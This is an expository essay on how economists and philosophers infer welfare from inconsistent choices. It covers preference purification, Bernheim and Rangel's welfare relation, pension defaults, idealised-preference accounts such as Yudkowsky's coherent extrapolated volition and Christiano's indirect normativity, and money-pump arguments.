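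This calculation works only if the economist already knows which parts of the model are mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. An economist who regards the extra weight on losses as a bias will take the lower figure. But the inconsistency does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

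Infante and colleagues accept purification in some cases. Household energy suppliers often sell an identical product at different prices, and a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing has made a mistake. An economist can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's mind, but has no comparable way to rank a mug against $5.

Infante and colleagues mainly object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use the method don't believe this literally, but they assume that everyone has a hidden capacity to form coherent preferences, which would show itself if the errors stopped. Infante and colleagues argue that psychology gives no reason to expect this. Some economists identify the rational agent with what psychologists call "System 2", which is slow,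 reflective thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic thinking of "System 1". But System 2 evolved later and mostly helps when System 1 runs into difficulty, so it may not be able to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

They test the assumption with a thought experiment about Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is a version of Joe who has none of his limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control but otherwise feels as Joe does. He knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better for him, because no known formula converts health into enjoyment. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever one catches his eye. If rationality required him to have a preference, he would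 have to invent one, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held it all along.

LSE's Business Review blog carries a similar argument. Basic desires, such as for health and tasty food, are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. A person who chooses differently on different occasions may simply have traded them off in two of these ways.

Hausman replied that we can identify Joe's preference without supposing that there is a rational agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Joe also values small pleasures and a little spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had left some of his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he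 might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which of these moments represents his true self doesn't help, since his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

Hausman also suggested presenting the options in an unbiased experiment. Infante and colleagues point to preference reversals, where neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

A later reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to defend purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, the economist need not claim that any process in Joe's head would produce them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't establish that Joe has only one set of purified preferences. He could make either a preference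 for cake or a preference for fruit fit with the rest of his attitudes by adjusting some of them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) also responds to the inner-agent objection.

The critics have not shown that hidden preferences never exist. Some employees who stay out of a pension plan would surely join if they read the form. But an economist needs evidence of a hidden preference in each case, and it is not enough that employees choose differently when the default changes.

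### Ranking only what people never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge welfare without appealing to hidden preferences. They respect people's choices where these agree and make no judgment where they conflict.

They describe each decision by a menu *X*, which is the set of options available, and a frame *d*, which is anything else about the situation that might affect the choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the default, the order of the options, or a number that the person has just seen. (Bernheim and Rangel's own term for a frame is an "ancillary condition".) *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from that menu in that frame. The economist also decides which combinations of menu and frame to admit as evidence. Then *x* is better than *y*, written *x P*\* *y*, if

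*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every admitted (*X*, *d*) in which *x* and *y* are both on the menu.

In words, *x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Suppose an employee can save 10% of her pay, save 3%, or save nothing. One form requires her to tick a box to join the plan, and another requires her to tick a box to stay out. She would choose as follows:

| Menu | Tick to join | Tick to stay out |
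|---|---|---|
| 3% or 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Nothing or 10% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing or 3% | Nothing | 3% |
| All three | Nothing | 3% |

She never chooses 10% when 3% is available, so 3% is better for her than 10%. Saving nothing is also better than 10%, for the same reason. But given the choice between saving 3% and saving nothing, she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, so the method doesn't rank them. That does not mean they are equally good. Her employer can use the method to rule out enrolling her at 10%, but not to decide which form to use.

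This relation cannot be circular. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and the person had to choose one of the three. They could not choose A because C is available, B because A is available, or C because B is available, which would leave them nothing to choose. The argument requires the economist to know, or be able to predict, what the person would choose from every finite menu in at least one frame.

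People can still make circular choices from pairs. Someone might pick job A over B, B over C, and C over A, but pick A when offered all three. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked because the person has chosen each when the other was available. The relation is therefore not always transitive, but a person following it would never fall victim to a money pump. A least-squares utility function, like the one Armstrong builds, has to assign a number to the difference in utility between A and C.

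They also prove that their relation never ranks an option below anything else on a menu if a person would choose that option from the menu in some admitted frame. Any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

In experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the prices students would pay depended on an irrelevant number they had seen. Bernheim and Rangel's rule in effect treats such a student as a separate self after each number, and counts something as an improvement only if every self prefers it. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Under the rule, buying it for $10 makes the student better off and buying it for $60 makes them worse off, but the rule doesn't settle whether they gain or lose at prices between $16 and $56.

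### The cost of leaving questions open

Each extra frame can remove rankings but never add any. Suppose the employee also attends a talk about poverty in old age, and afterwards picks 10% from all three options. Neither of the other two is now better than 10%, because she has chosen 10% when both were available. 10% isn't better than either of them, because she chose each of them earlier when 10% was available, and so her choice after the talk leaves no pair of options ranked.

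Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their relation may rank very little when choices conflict badly. But they prove that if a person's choices in every frame come close to maximising a single utility function, the relation comes close to that function's ranking. The answer is therefore stable, in Hadamard's sense, for people who are nearly coherent.

To get more rankings, the economist can exclude some frames. If the talk was misleading, ignoring it restores the rankings in the table. Also ignoring the tick-to-join form, perhaps because employees tend not to read it, puts 3% above nothing. Ignoring the tick-to-stay-out form instead puts 3% below nothing. The employer wanted to know which of the two is better, and the answer depends on which form the economist ignores.

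Bernheim and Rangel try to constrain this decision by excluding a choice only if the person misunderstood what was available. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors don't want to be run over but haven't noticed a car coming from the right. Evidence about attention, memory or brain function can help identify such cases. Where nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

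This standard is narrower than the purifiers' list of human failings, and evidence can sometimes show whether a choice meets it. But disregarding misinformed choices while respecting impulsive or lazy ones is a normative judgement. It is also unclear how the standard applies to an employee who understood the form but couldn't be bothered to send it in.

Another idea is to ask people which of their own choices should count. Suppose someone plans on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, but then picks cake. On Monday, they could say which choice they want us to respect. But they would be answering a day ahead, just as they planned a day ahead, so their answer cannot settle whether people judge better in advance or in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel add that a choice between choices is just another choice, so giving it priority leads to the same regress as Armstrong's use of meta-preferences.

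The economist also has to decide what belongs to the frame and what belongs to the option. Counting every detail of the situation as part of the option would rule out conflicts altogether, as with Broome's reply about context. Bernheim and Rangel propose imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if an official picks it, so colour belongs to the option. If the official picks the cake, it is no longer "cake that I chose on Tuesday", so the time of choice belongs to the frame. They accept that other economists may classify some features differently, and say that their method will at least show where the disagreement lies.

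### Learning from employees who ignore the default

Bernheim and Rangel's method is hard to apply to the pension data, because each employee joined the company only once and faced only one default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that it is still possible to learn something about the group. They make four assumptions:

- The default does not change what people prefer.
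- The employees who face each default do not differ systematically, as would be the case if the company assigned defaults at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose.
- The default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so nobody joins only when joining is not the default.

Under these assumptions, an employee who goes against the default reveals a preference. Those who sign up when they have to act want the pension, and those who opt out of automatic enrolment do not. Let *Y*<sub>0</sub> be the share who join when they have to sign up, and *Y*<sub>1</sub> the share who are in the plan under automatic enrolment. Among people who ignore the default, the share who want to join is

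*Y*<sub>0</sub> / (*Y*<sub>0</sub> + 1 − *Y*<sub>1</sub>).

With Madrian and Shea's rates, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.14), or about 78%. The calculation leaves out the 37% who follow the default, who are the people the policy affects. The share of all employees who want to join could be anywhere from 49%, if none of these followers want to, to 86%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, the economist needs an assumption about how the followers compare with the other employees.

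The simplest assumption is that following the default is unrelated to wanting a pension among employees who are alike in ways the economist can measure, such as age and pay. The economist can then attribute the preferences of consistent employees to similar employees who followed the default. If the two groups were alike overall, 78% of all employees would want to join. This assumption could easily be false. For example, people who expect to leave the company soon may care less about the pension and also be less inclined to deal with the paperwork.

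As a second approach, Goldin and Reck suggest finding something that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. Time pressure might do this. If 5% of employees opt out of the pension when they have time but stay enrolled when rushed, the economist learns that those employees do not want it. The economist must still assume something about the preferences of employees who follow the default even when they have plenty of time.

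In their own analysis of pension data, Goldin and Reck found that a sizeable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. They conclude that, under plausible assumptions, most employees overall do too. Employees likely to leave within two years were disproportionately against enrolling. The conclusion about the majority does not need a very strong assumption. At Madrian and Shea's rates, 49% of employees are already known to want the pension, so more than half of all employees want it if more than one in 37 of the followers does.

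If the fourth assumption fails, employees' choices can understate how many of them want a pension. Suppose 40% of employees never join, 30% follow the default, and 30% resent being steered and do the opposite. Then 30% join under each default, so 70% appear to reject the plan whatever the company does. Yet if everyone in the last two groups would prefer to have a pension, 60% of employees want one. The third assumption can fail too, since an employee who misunderstands the plan's fees may refuse it under both defaults and count as consistently opposed.

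The method estimates how many people want something, but it cannot identify what any particular follower wants. It also assumes that each follower has a preference. If Infante and colleagues are right, some followers may have nothing in their minds that settles the matter, like SuperReasoner in front of the cake, and for those employees the 78% figure would estimate a preference that does not exist.

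### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, thinks economists should stop trying to rank outcomes for people. In work published since 2004, he proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they want at the time. A person whose choices are inconsistent can still benefit from having more to choose from. Sugden thinks of such a person as taking responsibility for all their past, present and future choices, even those they would now make differently. He values markets because they let people make trades that benefit both sides.

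This removes the need to find out what anyone prefers, but it gives less guidance. If opting out is easy, both of the company's defaults leave employees with the same options, so comparing opportunities gives no reason to choose between them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, also object that Sugden's approach gives little guidance about addicts who want to stop, or about sellers who manipulate their customers. A baker who puts the best cakes in the window seems to be doing nothing wrong. A supermarket that pumps scent through its aisles to change shoppers' moods is a harder case, and Sugden offers no clear test for separating the two.

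Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists disagree about inconsistent people because they hold different values, and that they should state those values. Two of these values conflict only when choices are inconsistent. The first, consumer sovereignty, is that whatever a person chooses in a situation is better for them in that situation. The second is that what is better for a person does not depend on irrelevant features of the situation. If the employee joins the pension under one default and stays out under the other, the first value implies that joining is better for her in one case and worse in the other, which the second rules out. Purifiers give up the first value, Sugden gives up the second, and Bernheim and Rangel keep both by not judging which choice is better for the employee.

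Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare the situations in which a person chooses to voters in an election. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank *x* above *y* if every voter does, its ranking of *x* and *y* must depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may always get their way. If a person has a definite ranking in each of several situations, the same theorem applies to combining them. An economist who wants a complete ranking for everyone has to break one of the conditions, for instance by always following the choices a person makes when calm. Armstrong's weights avoid the theorem by using the strengths of preferences as well as their order, but then someone has to put the strengths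 from different situations on a common scale.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's own proposal, consumer autonomy, is a weaker form of consumer sovereignty. Under it, an economist should defer to a choice only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on it. An employee who knows that people tend to stick with defaults, and sticks with hers anyway, meets this condition, while a shopper who has not noticed the scent does not. Knowledge is not enough, because an addict may know exactly what is influencing them and wish that it weren't. They think the person must also accept the influence, though they have no formal model of this yet. They suggest that people compare how the same decision looks to them from different situations. Joe, for example, would have to justify the view he takes in the cafeteria to himself in front of the mirror, and vice versa.

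## Asking what a person would want after reflection

Joe, who chooses the cake in the cafeteria and regrets it in front of the mirror, might reach a settled view if he could think the question through with all the facts and no time limit. Philosophers use the term idealisation for replacing what a person wants with what they would want under better conditions. This is attractive for a value learner because the person's own reflection would separate mistakes from preferences, so no designer would have to list the mistakes in advance. Armstrong does not offer his utility function as an ideal of this kind, since he builds it from preferences people already have.

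### Brandt, Railton and Rawls

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts. A smoker's craving, for example, might not survive enough thought about lung disease.

In Peter Railton's version, from the 1980s, what is good for a person is what an adviser, the same person with full information, would want them to want in their actual position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want water or another clear drink instead. The adviser has to consider Lonnie's position because their needs differ, just as someone who knows every road doesn't need a map but would want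 a lost traveller to have one.

These are called full-information accounts. John Rawls described a different process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, and adjusts both until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He asked, but did not settle, whether such a state exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone could reach it.

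### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known attempt to give an AI a goal of this kind. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition is to work out what someone would choose after changes such as learning where the diamond is.

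Yudkowsky proposes working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because someone who reflects alone misses the influence of other people.

A person's volition depends largely on their wish to be a better person. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

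The full proposal covers all of humankind, but Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which one person's extrapolation can go badly:

| Term | Meaning | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is random or too hard to predict | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict each other | You won't want the banana if you get it, but will complain if you don't |
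| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the present person | Your future self puts a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons you cannot grasp |

Large spread means the answer is not unique or depends on a tiny detail. Muddle is the familiar problem of inconsistent preferences. Distance matches none of Hadamard's conditions, because an answer can exist, be unique and be stable, yet still make no sense to the person it is supposed to serve.

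"Coherent" refers mainly to agreement between people. A wish is coherent if many people's extrapolated volitions strongly support it and few strongly oppose it. But a person whose volition has a lot of spread or muddle on some question adds little to the agreement, so agreement between people depends partly on how coherent each person's own volition is.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many conflicts, since disagreements often come from factual mistakes or too little thought. Where wishes still diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely. He accepted that humanity might want nothing in this sense, and he would not force an answer. The designers could vary how far they extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation, but they should stop if neither produced coherence.

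Unlike a reward model or Armstrong's least-squares rule, which produce numbers however incoherent the data are, Yudkowsky's method can return the result that the problem has no solution, but this may leave a machine with nothing to maximise.

### Christiano's attempt at an exact definition

Yudkowsky did not say how to carry out the extrapolation. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to specify the goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of values.

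Christiano's definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain. The model is placed in a simulated environment with practically unlimited computing power, where the simulated person can reflect for centuries. The utility function is whatever they eventually settle on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the idea, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>", which is easy to state and very hard to calculate. The AI would have to estimate the result without running the simulation, just as a person can guess that the result would not favour torture.

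Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

A fully specified program has one output, so if the simulated person reaches an answer, there is only one. But they might never reach it, or the process might distort it. In a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, *formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader compared the simulated person to someone kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, who might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making the place pleasant and creating a community to work with. He conceded that their values could still change, for example if they realised that they existed only in a hypothetical situation and revised their opinion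 of how much people in such situations matter.

Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making the place pleasant and creating a community to work with. He conceded that their values could still change. For example, someone who realised they existed only in a hypothetical situation might change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

Another participant argued that an exact definition may be useless to the machine. Suppose the definition contains the brain data only in a coded form that no feasible computer can decode. The definition still picks out the same utility function, and we can be fairly sure that this function condemns torture. But an AI that has only the definition cannot work that out, because we are relying on knowledge about people that the definition does not contain.

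*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the technical choices conceal ethical ones. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but people who have never been hungry may have less sympathy for those who are. Someone also has to choose whose brain to simulate, at what age, in which surroundings and for how long. If the system serves only one person, the first choice is settled but the others remain, and few people have any intuition about whether a simulation should run for two centuries or ten.

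### Whether the idealised person is a good judge

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no single point of view can take in all the lives a fully informed adviser would have to compare.

Sobel starts from the idea that a description is not enough to show what a life is like for the person living it, so the adviser needs first-hand experience of each life. If they live the lives one after another and remember them all, they cannot find out what it is like to grow up in an Amish community without knowing about the alternatives, because they already know about them. If they instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, they have to combine many points of view that were formed separately, and Sobel sees no reason to expect one consistent verdict. Recovering so many memories at once might also affect their judgement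 in ways unrelated to the merits of the lives.

There is a good defence of idealisation in ordinary decisions, which don't require comparing every possible life. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, not about life as an opera singer, and more information can improve a judgement even if complete information is impossible. This defence helps an ambitious value learner much less, because a complete utility function has to rank the opera singer's life too.

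Connie Rosati asked in 1995 why the actual person should care what the adviser wants. To absorb and appreciate all that information, the adviser would need different abilities from the actual person and probably a different personality. A timid person and a bold one respond differently to the same facts about mountaineering, so the adviser's temperament affects the advice. If the adviser has changed too much, the actual person has no obvious reason to defer to the adviser's wishes.

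Railton partly anticipates this, since his adviser chooses for the actual person, not for someone with the adviser's own tastes. But the adviser still has to care about that person in the right way. Sobel imagined an adviser who, after experiencing far richer lives, sees an ordinary life much as we see life with severe brain damage, and concludes that the person would be better off dead.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson applied these objections to a one-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal in 2013. They suggested replacing the single adviser with a parliament of differently informed versions of the person, who would vote or negotiate. No member would have to remember every life. But the designer or the person has to supply the parliament's voting rules.

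A designer could answer Sobel's objection by giving the adviser a vastly larger mind, but that would strengthen Rosati's objection by making the adviser even less like the person. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that perform a computation he cannot explain, except to say that it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien who started out as Carlsmith.

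In his essay, Yudkowsky responds to such cases with caution, suggesting that very distant versions of people should find it easier to veto something than to demand it. If our distant future selves would mysteriously adore cheesecake, an AI should perhaps stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them. He also considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. But a judge from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including some of its moral progress. We therefore can't tell from a present person's horror whether the person or the extrapolation is wrong.

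### Carlsmith's argument that someone has to choose

Carlsmith accepts that reflection can reveal mistakes, but he questions the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. When we want to know the time, we trust the person whose watch is accurate, because there is a fact about the time for the watch to match. On the view he questions, the idealised judgement is what makes something valuable, so there is no separate fact about a person's values for it to match, and accuracy cannot be the test of a good idealisation.

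The procedure therefore needs some other justification, and Carlsmith considers three places it could come from.

Giving a person all the facts may not settle what they would want after reflection. If partial knowledge of the world cannot settle how someone should weigh loyalty against fairness, complete knowledge probably won't either. Reflective equilibrium also requires a decision about how much simplicity should count against intuition. Scientists may favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, but here there is no independent truth for simplicity to track. Even the advice to reflect in a calm mood favours calm judgements over passionate ones.

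The choice of reflection procedure might come from the person's actual attitudes, as when Yudkowsky appeals to the people we wish we were. But those attitudes may conflict too, which leads to the same regress as Armstrong's use of meta-preferences. This approach also has to explain why, if Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want that, her wish should count for more than her desire. And people can endorse the wrong procedure, such as one that fixes their beliefs early and keeps them permanently deceived.

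The choice of procedure might instead depend on the attitudes the person would have after idealisation, but this is circular. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure does not help much. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing, because it led them to care about paperclips. Carlsmith also tries adding layers of checking. Ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, with other copies approving every step. But he then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop.

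Different reasonable procedures for reflection may agree. If they don't, Carlsmith thinks no further fact about the person determines which is right. The person has to choose, and the choice partly creates their values. He adds that even full agreement would not settle the matter. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

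A machine might try to predict this choice too. But it would have to predict what the person would choose if asked at a particular time and in a particular way, and someone would have to pick both.

### An example in which the order of arguments matters

Suppose Mara is deciding how to divide a legacy between strangers in need and her family. Let *s* be the share she thinks should go to the strangers. She starts at *s* = 0.5. One good argument supports giving everything to the strangers (*s* = 1), and another supports giving everything to her family (*s* = 0). She takes an argument seriously only if its conclusion is within 0.6 of her present view, and otherwise dismisses it as absurd. An argument she takes seriously moves her halfway towards its conclusion.

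If she hears the argument for strangers first, she moves to 0.75. The argument for family is now 0.75 away, so she dismisses it. However often she hears both arguments again, she keeps moving towards 1. If she hears the argument for family first, she ends up at 0. The table also shows what happens if she starts with a slight preference for her family:

| Starting view | Argument heard first | View after hearing both | Final view |
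|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Strangers | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.50 | Family | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.41 | Strangers | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.39 | Strangers | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first two rows, Mara has heard the same arguments, and further reflection only confirms her view. Both endpoints are reflective equilibria, so a final answer exists but is not unique. A designer can make it unique by always presenting the argument for strangers first. But the answer is then unstable, because a difference of 0.02 in her starting view moves her to the opposite extreme, as the bottom two rows show.

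With a different psychology, reflection has no endpoint. Suppose each argument moves Mara halfway toward its conclusion, even when she has heard it before. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, her view ends up swinging between about two thirds after the argument for strangers and one third after the argument for family. A designer could take the average, one half, but nothing in Mara's reflection picks out that value.

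Carlsmith imagines a less mechanical example, a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before reading it, but will think afterwards that it opened their eyes. Full information seems to require reading the book, but which opinion someone ends up with may depend on the order in which they read it and everything else.

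### Whether deliberation makes people more coherent

Mara is invented, and real people who are good at reflecting might be less sensitive to the order of arguments. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, who should be among the best at reflecting. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because people are supposed to use such principles to correct their judgements about cases.

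In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of each dilemma. This did not shrink the effects of order and wording, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. The studies concern short exercises with hypothetical cases, so they cannot show where centuries of thought would lead. But they count against assuming that a little reflection, or even a career of it, removes arbitrary influences.

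Deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, provide more encouraging evidence. In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings of policies before and after these polls. Afterwards, more of the rankings fitted a single shared dimension, such as left to right, especially on issues that had received little public attention. This makes circular majority votes less likely. But it is mainly evidence that people came to see an issue in similar terms. Each person's ranking could already have been transitive, and a different briefing might have led the group to organise the issue differently. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which people revised their inconsistent choices.

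Some philosophers have had more theoretical reasons to hope for convergence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in given circumstances. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he wrote that the earlier book's account of how people can rationally criticise their most basic desires was wrong. He now looks for a better account in the nature of agency.

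### Letting people choose their own procedure

If someone has to choose the procedure, the obvious candidate is the person whose values are at stake. Suppose Mara starts at 0.41 and can pick which argument to hear first. Since she leans slightly towards her family, she might well pick the argument for family and end at 0, whereas the designer's fixed order would have taken her to 1. Letting her choose therefore takes a consequential decision away from the designer.

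The designer still has to decide when to ask her. Whether she first hears the argument for strangers or the one for family, she would then approve of that order. If she starts at exactly 0.5, she may have no preference about the order, even though it determines the outcome. The designer has also chosen to give her two arguments and to have a machine present them.

Yudkowsky wanted the first version of the extrapolation to find out what kind of extrapolation people would prefer, and then rewrite itself accordingly. But he acknowledges that it has to start with a definition of what people want, supplied by the programmers. Defining wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom would give the machine nowhere to begin. It can only start from the person's present idea of wisdom, work out what they would think after learning more, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting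 definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any endpoint that turned out to be a good place to live.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the task as combining the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". The plural is appropriate, but it means the result depends on the rule for combining them, even for one person with several equilibria.

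In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano defends a more gradual approach. People can take small steps, such as removing the threat of a catastrophe or giving themselves more time, and let each improved version of themselves approve the next step. The person can follow what is happening and object to it. He thinks this works well for the most obvious problems but eventually stops helping, leaving hard questions about which idealisation is best. Even the early steps involve value judgements, because people are not single coherent agents and different ways of reflecting could strengthen different sides of them.

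Small steps would not help Mara, because she approves of each move towards either extreme. But they make the designer's influence easier to notice and resist than it would be in a simulation that runs for centuries and returns only a utility function. The designer now influences the outcome through the starting point, the order of the steps and the options offered at each step, rather than by choosing the values.

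### Acting on what the endpoints share

Carlsmith also considers tolerating the disagreement among his possible idealised selves. Many useful concepts have vague boundaries. Some people are clearly bald, for example, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. His idealised selves may differ a great deal, but he doubts that many of them want to spend their lives eating bricks. If almost all of them reject something, he has good reason to avoid it, even if they could never agree on what is best.

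Both of Mara's endpoints similarly rule out burning the money. A machine could prevent that without knowing which endpoint is right, and could keep the money safe while she went on thinking. Yudkowsky suggests something similar when he says an AI might give humanity "emergency first aid" and leave the larger decisions to people. The approach is most convincing when waiting does little harm. If the strangers will die without the money this week, keeping it safe favours one answer to a question Mara is still considering.

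The agreement also covers fewer cases as the range of acceptable procedures grows, just as each new frame could only remove rankings from Bernheim and Rangel's method. A single strange but permissible way of reflecting can break a unanimous verdict. A designer can exclude that procedure or settle for a large majority, but a majority depends on how one counts the possible selves. Even perfect agreement that burning the money is worst does not determine how much better one division of the money is than another, which a utility function would have to do.

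## Proposals that do without a single utility function

A machine needs to know how much better one division of Mara's legacy is than another only if it has to maximise a utility function. Some researchers deny that it has to. It could instead learn a set of utility functions, follow rules that suit its job, or leave unclear cases to its user. Anyone who gives up the single function needs to answer the money pump argument, which is one of Armstrong's reasons for wanting a single function.

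### A recruiter who profits from circular preferences

Suppose someone prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to move to a job they like better. They start in job C. A recruiter charges them a dollar to move to B, another to move to A, and a third to move back to C. They now have the job they started with and three dollars less, and the recruiter can repeat the cycle.

This version fails against someone who knows in advance which trades they will be offered. They know that if they hold A, they will pay to return to C. Trading B for A would therefore leave them with C, which they like less than B, so they stop at B, having paid one dollar for a job they prefer. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) requires a money pump to make people pay for something they could have kept for free, even when they know in advance what they will face.

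The recruiter can manage this by asking for the money first. The person now has job A and learns that there will be up to three offers:

1. Pay a dollar to keep A for good, or hear the next offer.
2. Take B, or hear the next offer.
3. Take C, or keep A at no charge.

At the third offer they would take C, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus a dollar, so they pay the dollar. But they could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

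### Gaps that nobody has to exploit

A utility function also requires complete preferences, and the case for completeness is weaker. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg would not change that, so they do not value the two equally. If they own the egg, they could swap it for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but the two together leave them a dollar poorer.

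Thornley points out that their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. They can adopt a policy of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album, which they don't consider worse.

This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose they turn down A in order to choose between B and C later. The policy could make them act against a preference only by ruling out B for being worse than A and leaving them with C, when C is worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and they would have taken A at the start.

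The policy would also defeat the recruiter. However, by the third offer the person has turned down B, so they may not take C and must keep A, although they prefer C to A. Unlike people with gaps in their preferences, people with circular preferences cannot avoid exploitation without going against one of their preferences.

Preventing the reverse pump requires a stronger policy. Suppose the owner of the egg knows they can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. If they keep the egg, they miss out on the dollar. Thornley's policy, as stated, does not prevent this, because they had turned nothing down before keeping the egg. They must also look ahead and reject any plan that ends worse than another available plan.

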